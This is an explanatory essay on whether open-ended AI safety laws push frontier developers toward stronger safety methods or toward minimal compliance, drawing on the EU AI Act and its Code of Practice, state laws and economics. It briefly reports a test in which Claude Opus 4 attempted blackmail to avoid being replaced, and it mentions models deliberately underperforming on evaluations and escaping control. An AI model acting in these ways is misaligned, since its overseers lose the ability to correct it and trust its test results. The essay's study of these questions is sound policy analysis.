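# Whether open-ended AI safety duties reward stronger methods or minimal sufficient compliance

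## What is an open-ended safety duty, and what is in dispute?

An open-ended safety duty is a legal duty that sets a result or a standard of care and leaves the choice of method to the person or company bound by it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a book chapter on how to regulate advanced AI, contrasts a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which is open-ended. In AI regulation, such duties fall mostly on frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A legislature can tell these companies which tests to run and which safeguards to install, or it can require them to keep the risk acceptable and let them work out how.

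Researchers disagree about how developers will use the freedom an open-ended duty gives them. Some expect developers to look for stronger methods, which lower risk further or measure it more accurately than current ones. Others expect minimal compliance, meaning the cheapest conduct and evidence that developers think a regulator or court will accept.

### Three rules for one risk

Suppose a legislature worries that an AI model could help someone make a weapon. It could write any of these rules:

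- Before release, run the following named test on the model and report the score.
- Keep a documented process for finding and reducing the risk that the model helps someone make a weapon.
- Keep the risk that the model helps someone make a weapon at an acceptable level.

"Run the named test" is a method-prescriptive rule, meaning it names the test, technique or procedure to use. The developer knows in advance what to do, and an inspector only has to check that the developer did it. But the test may miss the danger. If it consists of exam questions, and the danger is a model that patiently helps an amateur through practical difficulties, a developer can pass the test, obey the law and still release a dangerous model. The test may also stay in the rulebook long after researchers have built a better one.

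"Keep a documented process" is a management-based rule, which requires a firm to plan, document and run its own risk management. The developer chooses the tests and safeguards but must record those choices and review them as circumstances change. An inspector can check that the process exists and that staff follow it, but can't tell from this alone whether the risk is low, because a firm can follow an orderly process and still make a bad decision.

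An open-ended safety duty requires the developer to keep risk acceptable. The developer chooses the method and initially decides what "acceptable" means. A regulator or court judges the result case by case, perhaps only after someone has been harmed.

In its 2018 report on hazardous industries, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, placed these types in a wider scheme. It classified rules by whether they fix means or ends, and whether they address one source of risk or the whole problem. Prescriptive rules fix the means for one source of risk, while management-based rules fix the means for the whole problem. General duties fix the end for the whole problem. The law professor Cary Coglianese's *NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* gives the example "Keep workplace free from recognized hazards". The fourth type, the performance-based rule,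 fixes a measurable output for one source of risk. For the weapon risk, that might be a maximum share of dangerous requests that the model may answer. Such a target also leaves the choice of method open, but it specifies much of what the word "acceptable" leaves undefined.

The National Academies committee observed that regulators tend to combine management-based rules with specific ones. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, find both in the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses outright and requires a continuing risk-management process for others. Schuett and colleagues distinguish legislation, the regulations that agencies issue under it, and the voluntary standards that technical bodies write, and each layer is more specific than the one above. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is presumed to have met the law. A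 developer's engineers can therefore end up working from something close to a checklist, even when the statute sets an open-ended duty.

### What developers test and publish

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A model may fail at a task when simply asked to do it, but succeed once the tester supplies tools, better prompts or extra training. Elicitation is the effort to bring out this full ability. The aim, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is to find the ability that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because testers can always find another way to raise the score, and how much is appropriate remains an open question.

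An alignment method is a technique for making a model act as its developers and users intend. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones those people prefer.

Developers also write safety frameworks, which are written policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. In the frameworks that Schuett and colleagues described in 2024, developers typically named capabilities that would call for extra protection, promised evaluations to detect them, listed the safeguards that would follow, and committed to pause if they could not put those safeguards in place. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough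 for a stated use. It demands more than a system card because the developer has to argue that what it did was enough, not just list it.

### What counts as a stronger method

Some stronger methods reduce risk, such as a filter that catches more requests for weapons advice or a training technique that makes the model refuse them more reliably. Other stronger methods measure risk better, and the main example is better elicitation. Measurement improves safety only when someone acts on the result, and the result may be unwelcome.

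Suppose a developer's safety framework calls for extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of weapon-related tasks. The model completes 20 per cent of them with plain prompts, and 60 per cent with tools and a little extra training. The model and the danger are the same in both tests, but only a developer that runs the stronger test must pay for safeguards, delay the release or explain why it did neither.

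Something similar happened to Anthropic's reputation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a full system card. Fortune (2025) noted that some other leading companies had not published one for their models. The card described a test in which the model attempted blackmail after learning that its operators meant to replace it. The scenario was fictional and highly contrived, but the result still produced alarming headlines, and a second Fortune (2025) article argued that hiding such results would be worse. A developer that never runs this kind of test has no such result to publish. In a comment collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*, David Manheim compared the situation to only one car company publicly counting the people its cars killed or injured. He wrote that the company would look "monstrously unsafe" but would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down.

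A developer that finds a better method must still decide how to use it. Suppose a new filter catches the same share of dangerous requests as the old one at a tenth of the cost. The developer can install it and keep the savings, leaving the public as safe as before. It can keep spending the old budget and catch more dangerous requests. Or it can use the filter mainly as evidence, running impressive demonstrations for its safety case while the protection of ordinary users hardly changes. All three count as innovation in compliance, and a duty to keep risk acceptable permits any of them if the risk was already acceptable. A method can also improve protection while making the safety case less persuasive, as the more accurate test does in the elicitation example.

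### The argument for leaving the method open

Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start with high-level principles for frontier developers, such as a requirement to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Their term "principle" is broader than "open-ended duty" because they also apply it to approaches that other writers call management-based.

They argue that experts understand the risks of frontier models poorly, that the risks change quickly, and that best practice for testing dangerous capabilities did not exist when they wrote. A legislator who wrote a specific test into law under those conditions would probably choose the wrong one. Developers are better placed to choose because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay far more than other research institutions, and can give their staff unrestricted access to the models. Their advantage is clearest in elicitation,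 because the techniques that work best differ between models and the people who built a model know which ones work on it.

Schuett and colleagues also argue that letting a developer decide how to satisfy a principle gives it reason to refine its safety practices and invent new ones. It loses that reason if the law prescribes the measures, because it has to install them whatever else it discovers. They add that a regulator can judge a practice more easily than it can specify one, since an official who could not have designed a good evaluation may still recognise a weak safety case. They also expect the handful of companies concerned to be rich enough to live with some legal uncertainty.

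Their advice varies by safety practice. They consider nine that the British government listed in 2023 and conclude that requirements for evaluations should stay abstract at every level, including voluntary standards. The most abstract version would require only "adequate methods" of testing. Reporting requirements should be quite specific, partly because companies have their own reasons to withhold information. Security requirements should fall in between. Their case for freedom therefore applies especially to evaluation, where a stronger method can count against the developer that uses it.

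All this is reasoning from stated assumptions, not a test of how AI developers behave. The weakest step is the inference that developers who are free to use better methods will invest in them. Permission removes an obstacle but gives them no motive to do so. A developer told to "run the named test" gains no legal advantage from a better test, and one told to "keep the risk acceptable" gains an advantage only if the better test improves its standing with the reviewer. Schuett and colleagues write that developers would be encouraged to find "more efficient" practices, but that phrase covers both getting more safety from a given budget and getting the same safety for less money.

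They concede much of this. They write that principles can lead to over- or under-compliance, depending on the firm's risk profile, and that market incentives will probably push developers to underinvest in safety. They leave open whether this underinvestment favours specific rules, because companies will interpret principles to suit themselves, or favours principles, because companies under specific rules tick boxes and hunt for loopholes. They illustrate the second problem with Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, which shows that minimal compliance also occurs under specific rules.

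Their recommendation therefore depends on regulators and outside parties closely watching how developers comply. That might mean demanding a safety case before each deployment, placing officials permanently in developers' offices and having independent evaluators test the models. Governments must also build expertise urgently, and requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, applies the central advice to the United Kingdom, recommending principles that companies must meet, with little prescription about how. A legislature that enacted the principles but neglected the oversight would follow only part of Schuett and colleagues' proposal.

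### The argument for regulating the process

Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, also distrust fixed rules but prefer to regulate how firms manage risk. They object to what policymakers call "guardrails" because AI is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to know where to put them. A ban on racial variables, for instance, will not stop a model from discriminating if it can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. Performance targets are also difficult to apply to general-purpose models, because the harmful outputs are too numerous or too hard to define, and an outside regulator may be unable to monitor them in practice.

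They would instead put firms on a "leash." A developer would document what its system is for and how it might fail, set up procedures to reduce those risks, check whether the procedures worked, and revise them. The regulator could require particular practices, such as adversarial testing, and demand access to the documents and training information. Outside auditors could review the plan. The paper suggests that such a review might have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road, because a reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation, which the paper qualifies with "perhaps," but it shows how an outsider could get a firm to test better without a rule requiring that specific test.

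Coglianese and Crum also discuss human-guided training, in which engineers build expert knowledge into a model's training, for example by recording where radiologists look when they read a scan. The technique costs money and does not always work. They say a management-based rule would not force a firm to use it, but would require the firm to consider it and explain whether and how to deploy it. A developer would therefore have to give a reason for rejecting a better method, which it could ignore without explanation under a bare duty to keep risk acceptable. However, that reason may be no more than a paragraph of text, unless someone competent reads it and can object.

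Coglianese and Crum cite studies of pollution and food safety in which risk fell under management-based rules, but warn that these rules do not guarantee good results. Regulators would have to decide which AI systems to cover, what measures to require for each and how strictly, and what role people inside and outside the firm should play in monitoring the system. Without continuing oversight, firms may simply "go through the motions" of producing plans and analyses. They conclude that some form of auditing is necessary, and that auditors need enough information about a model's training and operation to examine it. They also accept prescriptive rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm himself.

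### The worry that flexibility saves money

Critics of self-directed safety work begin with the incentives that Schuett and colleagues concede. Companies have less reason to spend on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, rather than to find as many failures as possible. The charge is plausible, but the figures offered with it come from other areas. One is that only 9 per cent of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release, which is weak evidence of how a frontier developer tests a model before launch.

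In elicitation, the same outcome could arise without any dishonesty. Suppose a team has three weeks before a launch. It tries a sensible set of prompts and tools, the score stays below the threshold, and the team stops. With another month, it might have found a technique that pushed the score over. No rule required the team to continue, and its report may look much like one from a team that searched hard and found nothing. A reviewer also cannot treat the low score as proof of safety, because current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

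The reviewer may also lack a clear standard to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could inspect AI companies, finds few substantive standards in existing regulations, which generally require a company to have some kind of safety and security policy. An auditor would often have little else to judge the company against. A developer could then write an undemanding policy, follow it and pass the audit.

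Both camps accept that developers hold most of the relevant knowledge and that their interests diverge from the public's. They disagree about whether a duty that leaves the method open can get developers to use that knowledge to make AI safer, and about how much outside scrutiny that would require. The strongest evidence that it can would be a developer choosing a method that was more expensive or made its systems look less safe, when it had good reason to think the alternative would pass review. Even then, the duty might not be the cause. The developer may have feared an accident, wanted to reassure its customers or employed researchers who insisted on the method, and it may have worked the same way before the duty existed.

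## What do AI safety laws ask of developers now?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws for frontier developers. The EU requires these companies to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and to test for them with up-to-date methods. The three states mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of the four sets a numerical limit on risk.

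### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. In a statement reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

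Article 55 contains the main duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its text, which requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Further duties cover incident reporting and cybersecurity.

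"Standardised" and "state of the art" can describe different methods. People need time to write a test down, try it and agree on it as a standard, so the best new technique usually has no standard yet. A developer could read the clause as requiring the best of the established tests, while a regulator could read it as requiring the newest one that works. The duty to mitigate risk doesn't mention the state of the art or specify how much risk may remain.

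Developers can show compliance by relying on a code of practice, which Article 56 provides for, or on an official European standard once one exists. Under Article 55, a developer that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. That wording lets a developer choose an unusual method, but the method only has to be adequate.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* states that the Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, states that this power begins on 2 August 2026. Other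 articles let the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

### How the EU's Code of Practice ranks methods

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process for signatories to follow, from identifying risks to reporting on each model. It also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has obeyed the Act.

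The glossary ranks methods by how advanced they are. "Best practice" means the methods that developers accept at a given time as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks". "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Samwald and colleagues define the loosest term, "appropriate", as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the method is best practice, state of the art or more innovative.

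Suppose most developers look for dangerous abilities by trying many prompts, and a university group then publishes a training technique that uncovers more of these abilities. Prompting remains best practice until developers accept that the new technique is better. But the new technique may already be state of the art, and a signatory that has promised state-of-the-art testing can't wait for its rivals to adopt it. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, similarly takes the Code's promise of a state-of-the-art safety framework to mean that developers must meet and exceed best practice.

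The definition leaves open how a technique reaches the forefront. A published result on one company's model may not hold for another's, and experts may disagree about which of two techniques works better. A developer that prefers its current test can use that uncertainty to argue that the new one is still unproven.

### Demanding tests, looser safeguards

The Code's highest standard applies mainly to measurement. It requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, risk modelling, risk estimation and elicitation (Samwald et al.). Testers must be at least as good as the relevant bad actors at drawing out what a model can do, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms during the test. The Code describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. The team in the earlier example, which had three weeks before a launch, would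 have only 15 business days.

Safeguards need only be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to defeat them. But in one of the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, Samwald and colleagues write that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few filters could do that. However, because the recital says "often" rather than "always", a developer with a reasonably good filter can argue that its own case is an exception.

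Better tests can still lead to better safeguards. The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to check whether safeguards work, including under attack. If a new attack gets past a developer's existing filter, the developer must consider this when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It may then need a better filter, even though the Code doesn't directly require the best one.

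The Code also covers better tests that appear after a model's release. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues list a material improvement in evaluation methods as an example of such grounds. The developer must then also do a new full risk assessment, again with state-of-the-art tests, although it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. No other clause in these laws or the Code comes closer to requiring developers to adopt better methods as they appear.

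Even under this clause, the developer makes the first judgement about whether an improvement is "material" and has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but can skip this if the model hasn't changed. A developer that ignored evaluation research might therefore go a long time without retesting an unchanged model.

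Models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one face lighter requirements. Under Samwald and colleagues' rules, a developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which may be one that was on sale before the Code appeared. If the new model scores no higher on a set of quick tests, and the developer sees no other reason to expect materially more risk, it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators. This sensibly reduces the work for small models, but it helps less when a developer's new flagship model outperforms everything it has released before.

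### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Under the Code (Samwald et al.), the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers and why they keep the risk acceptable, then apply them with a safety margin that allows for tests that don't elicit the model's full capabilities, later gains in capability, and safeguards that fail.

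If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. But two developers could set different thresholds for unacceptable risk. One might require extra safeguards when a model completes half of a set of weapon-related tasks, and another only when it completes 80 per cent. Each would comply if it could justify its threshold.

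The AI Office receives the material it needs to question that justification. A signatory must give it the full safety framework and a report on each model explaining why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Samwald and colleagues let the developer propose the standard but require it to disclose that standard to the AI Office. How much this constrains a developer depends on whether officials can recognise a weak argument.

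The Code encourages alternative methods, partly because they can save money. In a recital on innovation, Samwald and colleagues write that if a developer can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" with a more efficient method, others should recognise the method as an advance in the state of the art and consider adopting it. The cheaper, equally effective filter in the earlier example would qualify. The recital also encourages more precise methods, such as safeguards that block help with biological weapons without blocking useful biomedical work.

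Security is the area where the Code comes closest to naming methods. It lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and 256-bit encryption, in line with Schuett and colleagues' advice to make security requirements more specific than evaluation requirements. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change. Samwald and colleagues also require them to record why they chose a particular best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method. Developers therefore have to write an explanation whether or not they follow common practice.

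### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

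A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company. One of the ten is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer must explain its approach to best practice, but the law doesn't require that approach to be demanding.

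Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, fails to report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework. AGORA's copy of the law contains no penalty for leaving a catastrophic risk too high. It mentions developers "taking due care" only in the legislature's opening findings, which create no duty. By contrast, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reasonable care.

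California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. California's total could grow if a court found many violations, but the penalty for a single broken promise would be very small for a company that size.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new model. In the report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. According to AGORA's text, the law encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

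SB 53 is a management-based rule, not an open-ended duty to keep risk acceptable. A developer's conduct under it can show how companies behave when they write their own rules, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if the law required them to meet a level of safety.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment overhauled the law and brought it close to California's. Both laws use a $500 million revenue threshold. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's law, like California's, requires developers to publish a framework explaining their approach to catastrophic risk.

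The amended act also has much the same purpose as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says the legislature intends to increase transparency, and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. As in California, these words appear in the legislature's opening statement.

Enforcement will differ somewhat in New York, which will have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services alongside the state's Attorney General. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original figures as $10 million and $30 million.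 The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* repeats California's key wording, requiring a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists similar subjects for the framework, including safeguards, cybersecurity and outside evaluation, and says developers must update it every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that Illinois, like New York, sets a separate penalty for repeat violations.

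The main addition in Illinois is an audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, but an undemanding framework would still be easy to satisfy.

Some of Illinois's disclosure and whistleblower rules begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's framework duty is therefore the only one of the three that a state could enforce in 2026.

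Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, as generally requiring developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. This is a fair account of the state laws, but it understates what the EU requires, because Article 55 also requires developers to mitigate the risks they find.

### The missing federal law

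Congress had passed no comparable statute by July 2026. When the Illinois governor signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act, the Daily Herald reported. President Trump had issued an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to challenge state AI laws his administration considered burdensome. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act eight days later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

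An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but a federal statute can override one. According to AGORA's text of SB 53, the law will not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers would still have to meet the EU's duties for models they sell in Europe.

### If a better method appears tomorrow

The table's middle column shows whether the text of each duty would require a developer to switch methods if researchers published a clearly stronger one.

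| Duty | Must the developer use the better method? | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: evaluate models | Unclear. Tests must reflect the state of the art but also follow standardised protocols, which a new method may lack. | Article 55(1)(a) |
| EU AI Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Not expressly. The clause names no method and no level of acceptable risk. | Article 55(1)(b) |
| EU AI Act: comply without a code or standard | No, if the current method is adequate. | Article 55(2) |
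| EU Code: evaluation and elicitation | Yes, once the method is state of the art. For a model already on sale, a material improvement in testing methods calls for a new assessment. | Measures 1.2, 3.2 and 7.6; Appendix 3.2 |
| EU Code: safety framework | Yes, when the developer updates the framework, which must stay at least state of the art. | Measure 1.3 |
| EU Code: safeguards | Often, but not always. Safeguards must be appropriate. | Measure 5.1; recital (a) |
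| EU Code: security | No, if the current measures are appropriate and meet the stated objectives. | Measure 6.2; Appendix 4 |
| California: safety framework | No, unless the developer's own framework promises it. | Section 22757.12(a) and (b) |
| California: published reports | No. The law encourages better disclosure without requiring it. | Section 22757.12(c)(4) |
| New York: safety framework | No, on the same reasoning as in California. | Section 1421 |
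| Illinois: safety framework | No, unless the developer's own framework promises it. | Section 10(a) |

The clearest "yes" answers come from the Code, which is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it still has to satisfy Article 55, but can argue that a less advanced method is adequate. The Code's strongest requirements also apply to evaluation, where a better method may reveal a danger that the developer then has to address. A company deciding whether to sign has to weigh that possibility against the convenience of a recognised way to comply.

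### Complying by promising less

A company that must follow its own policy has a reason to be careful about what it promises. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, write frameworks under SB 53. Alder promises to test every model with the strongest published elicitation methods and to repeat the tests every three months. Birch promises to run "tests that we consider appropriate" before each release. Both then do the same work and skip a test in the autumn, but only Alder has broken its framework and could face a penalty.

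Alder gave the public more information and a firmer commitment than Birch did, but the law left Alder worse off. Alder might still benefit if customers, employees or insurers value its promise. SB 53 itself gives no credit for a more demanding framework, so a company that thinks only about the penalty would prefer Birch's wording.

The law places some limits on this strategy. A blank framework would fail because a large developer has to address all ten subjects. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Birch can't tell the public that its tests are the best available if it knows they aren't, but it can avoid that problem by making a more modest claim.

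A company can also weaken a promise it has already made. Under the text in AGORA, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need the state's approval or have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one. Alder could drop its three-monthly tests, explain that they had become too expensive, and comply with the new framework from then on. The public would at least learn of the change and could criticise it.

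A developer can use vague wording in good faith. If Alder's framework named a particular test, that promise would work like a self-imposed method-prescriptive rule. When a better test appeared, Alder would have to keep running the old one until it amended the framework, while Birch could switch at once. A developer may therefore choose general language because it expects methods to improve or because it wants a promise it can hardly break, and readers of the framework usually can't tell which.

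A duty to keep risk acceptable is harder to escape by rewriting a document. If Birch's model helped an amateur build a weapon, Birch couldn't defend itself by saying it had never promised to run the test that would have revealed the danger. A stronger method would then have some legal value, because it could help Birch find the problem in time and show a regulator that it had dealt with it. The duty only has this effect if someone outside the company makes the final decision on what risk is acceptable. Otherwise Birch could relax its definition of acceptable risk, just as it softened its promises.

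The EU's Code falls between these two kinds of duty. Developers write their own criteria, but they must justify them to the AI Office and keep their frameworks state of the art. A signatory that weakened its framework would have to record how and why, and the AI Office would have to accept its reasons. It would also risk falling below the state of the art.

Self-written duties are easier to enforce. California's Attorney General can prove that Alder missed a promised test with only the framework and a record of what Alder did. A regulator trying to prove that Birch's risk was unacceptable would have to settle a technical question on which experts may disagree. SB 53 also gave legal force to promises that companies had been making voluntarily; the legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks. And the law leaves other legal remedies in place, so a developer that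 promises very little can still face a lawsuit if its model hurts someone.

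## What would a cost-minimising developer do?

A developer that cares only about money will adopt a stronger method when the method saves it more than the switch costs. The size of the saving depends on the rule the developer faces. Economists have studied this since at least the 1980s, mostly for polluting factories, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI safety.

In an invented example, Alder, the developer with the demanding framework, sells a model that would cause $300 million of harm in an average year without safeguards. Amounts below are in millions of dollars a year. Removing an amount of harm *a* costs Alder 0.005*a*² with its current method. The first 100 costs 50 and the next 100 costs 150, because Alder takes the cheapest precautions first. A new method halves these costs, to 0.0025*a*², but retraining staff and rebuilding test systems to use it would cost the equivalent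 of 40 a year.

### A fixed floor and a bill for harm

A regulator could order Alder to remove at least 100 units of harm and shut the company down if it fell short. Alder would stop at 100, because removing more would earn it nothing. Reaching 100 would cost 50 with the old method or 25 with the new one. The new method would save 25, which is less than the switching cost of 40, so Alder would keep the old one.

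The regulator could instead charge Alder for all the harm that remains. Alder would then keep removing harm as long as removing the next dollar of it cost less than a dollar. That cost is 0.01*a* with the old method and 0.005*a* with the new one, so it reaches one dollar when *a* is 100 and 200 respectively. Switching methods lowers Alder's total costs from 250 (50 for safeguards and 200 for harm) to 200 (100 for each). The saving of 50 is more than the switching cost, so Alder adopts the new method and removes twice as much harm.

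Half of that saving comes from removing the first 100 more cheaply, which also happens under the floor. The other half comes from removing the second 100, which costs Alder 75 and avoids 100 in charges. Under the floor, Alder gains nothing by removing the second 100. If switching cost only 20, Alder would adopt the method under both rules, but under the floor it would keep the savings and the public would be no safer.

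Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, states that, in general, a firm adopts a cleaner technology if this reduces its combined bill for pollution control and pollution charges by more than the technology's fixed cost. Requate also summarises Milliman and Prince (1989), which ranked policies by how much an industry would save by adopting a new technology. Auctioned pollution permits came first, followed by pollution taxes and subsidies for cutting pollution. Free permits and fixed emission standards came last.

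Later economists objected that Milliman and Prince assumed the whole industry would adopt the technology and then added up the savings. A single firm deciding whether to adopt may face a different incentive, especially if its rivals' decisions change the price of permits. In a survey, Requate concludes that taxes and permits usually encourage new technology better than fixed standards in competitive markets, but that the ranking becomes ambiguous when markets are imperfect. He also found little evidence from real policies, partly because countries often regulate the same pollutant in several ways at once. Frontier AI has few developers, so the ranking may not hold there.

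Actual AI laws don't closely resemble either of Alder's two rules. They set no numerical floor, and no regulator charges developers for all the harm their models cause, although making developers liable for harm regardless of how careful they were would come close. A duty to keep risk acceptable can work like a floor if developers learn what level of risk the regulator accepts. Until then, the standard is uncertain, which creates different incentives from either rule.

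### Why a developer might hide a better method

The regulator's floor of 100 made sense when Alder had only the old method, because removing any more harm would have cost more than the harm itself. With the new method, the sensible level is 200, so a regulator that learns about the method has a good reason to raise the floor to that level.

Alder would then spend 100 a year, twice what it spent before the new method existed. If it could use the method secretly under the old floor, it would spend only 25. It may therefore hide the method or decide not to develop it. This is the ratchet effect, in which a firm is reluctant to show that it can do better because the requirement would then rise.

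The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the effect in 1980. It arises when a firm knows more about its costs than the regulator does and the regulator can't credibly promise to leave the requirement unchanged. Breaking such a promise may be good policy once the method exists. *Equilibrium incentives for adopting cleaner technology under emissions pricing* finds the same problem when a regulator adjusts a pollution price. The full adjustment is correct after firms have adopted the technology, but expecting it distorts their decision to adopt.

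A real regulator may not respond as precisely as the one in the example. *Firm incentives to promote technological change in pollution control*, Marin's (1991) comment on Milliman and Prince, points out that regulators typically choose pollution targets fairly arbitrarily because they don't know what it costs firms to meet them. Alder might then worry that the regulator would overreact to the new method, or hope that the regulator wouldn't notice it.

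Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise state-of-the-art testing, so a developer that publishes a better elicitation technique may oblige itself and rival signatories to use it. California's law creates much less pressure to adopt better techniques, because each developer sets its own requirements.

### Why a developer might reveal it anyway

Alder may benefit from disclosure if it has a rival. Birch, a second imaginary developer, has only the old method and also spends 50 to meet the floor of 100. If the regulator raises the floor to 200, Birch's costs rise to 200 while Alder's rise to 100. Birch may have to charge more or leave the market, and some of its customers may move to Alder.

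Alder pays an extra 50 under the higher floor, and Birch pays an extra 150. Ignoring the switching cost, Alder gains from disclosure if its extra profit exceeds a third of Birch's added cost. If Alder could otherwise have used the method secretly, it gives up 75 by disclosing, so its extra profit would have to exceed half of Birch's added cost.

*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models this choice. The regulator announces a standard, firms invest in ways to meet it more cheaply, and the regulator revises the standard before the firms compete for customers. Puller compares this with a case where the regulator can commit to the original standard.

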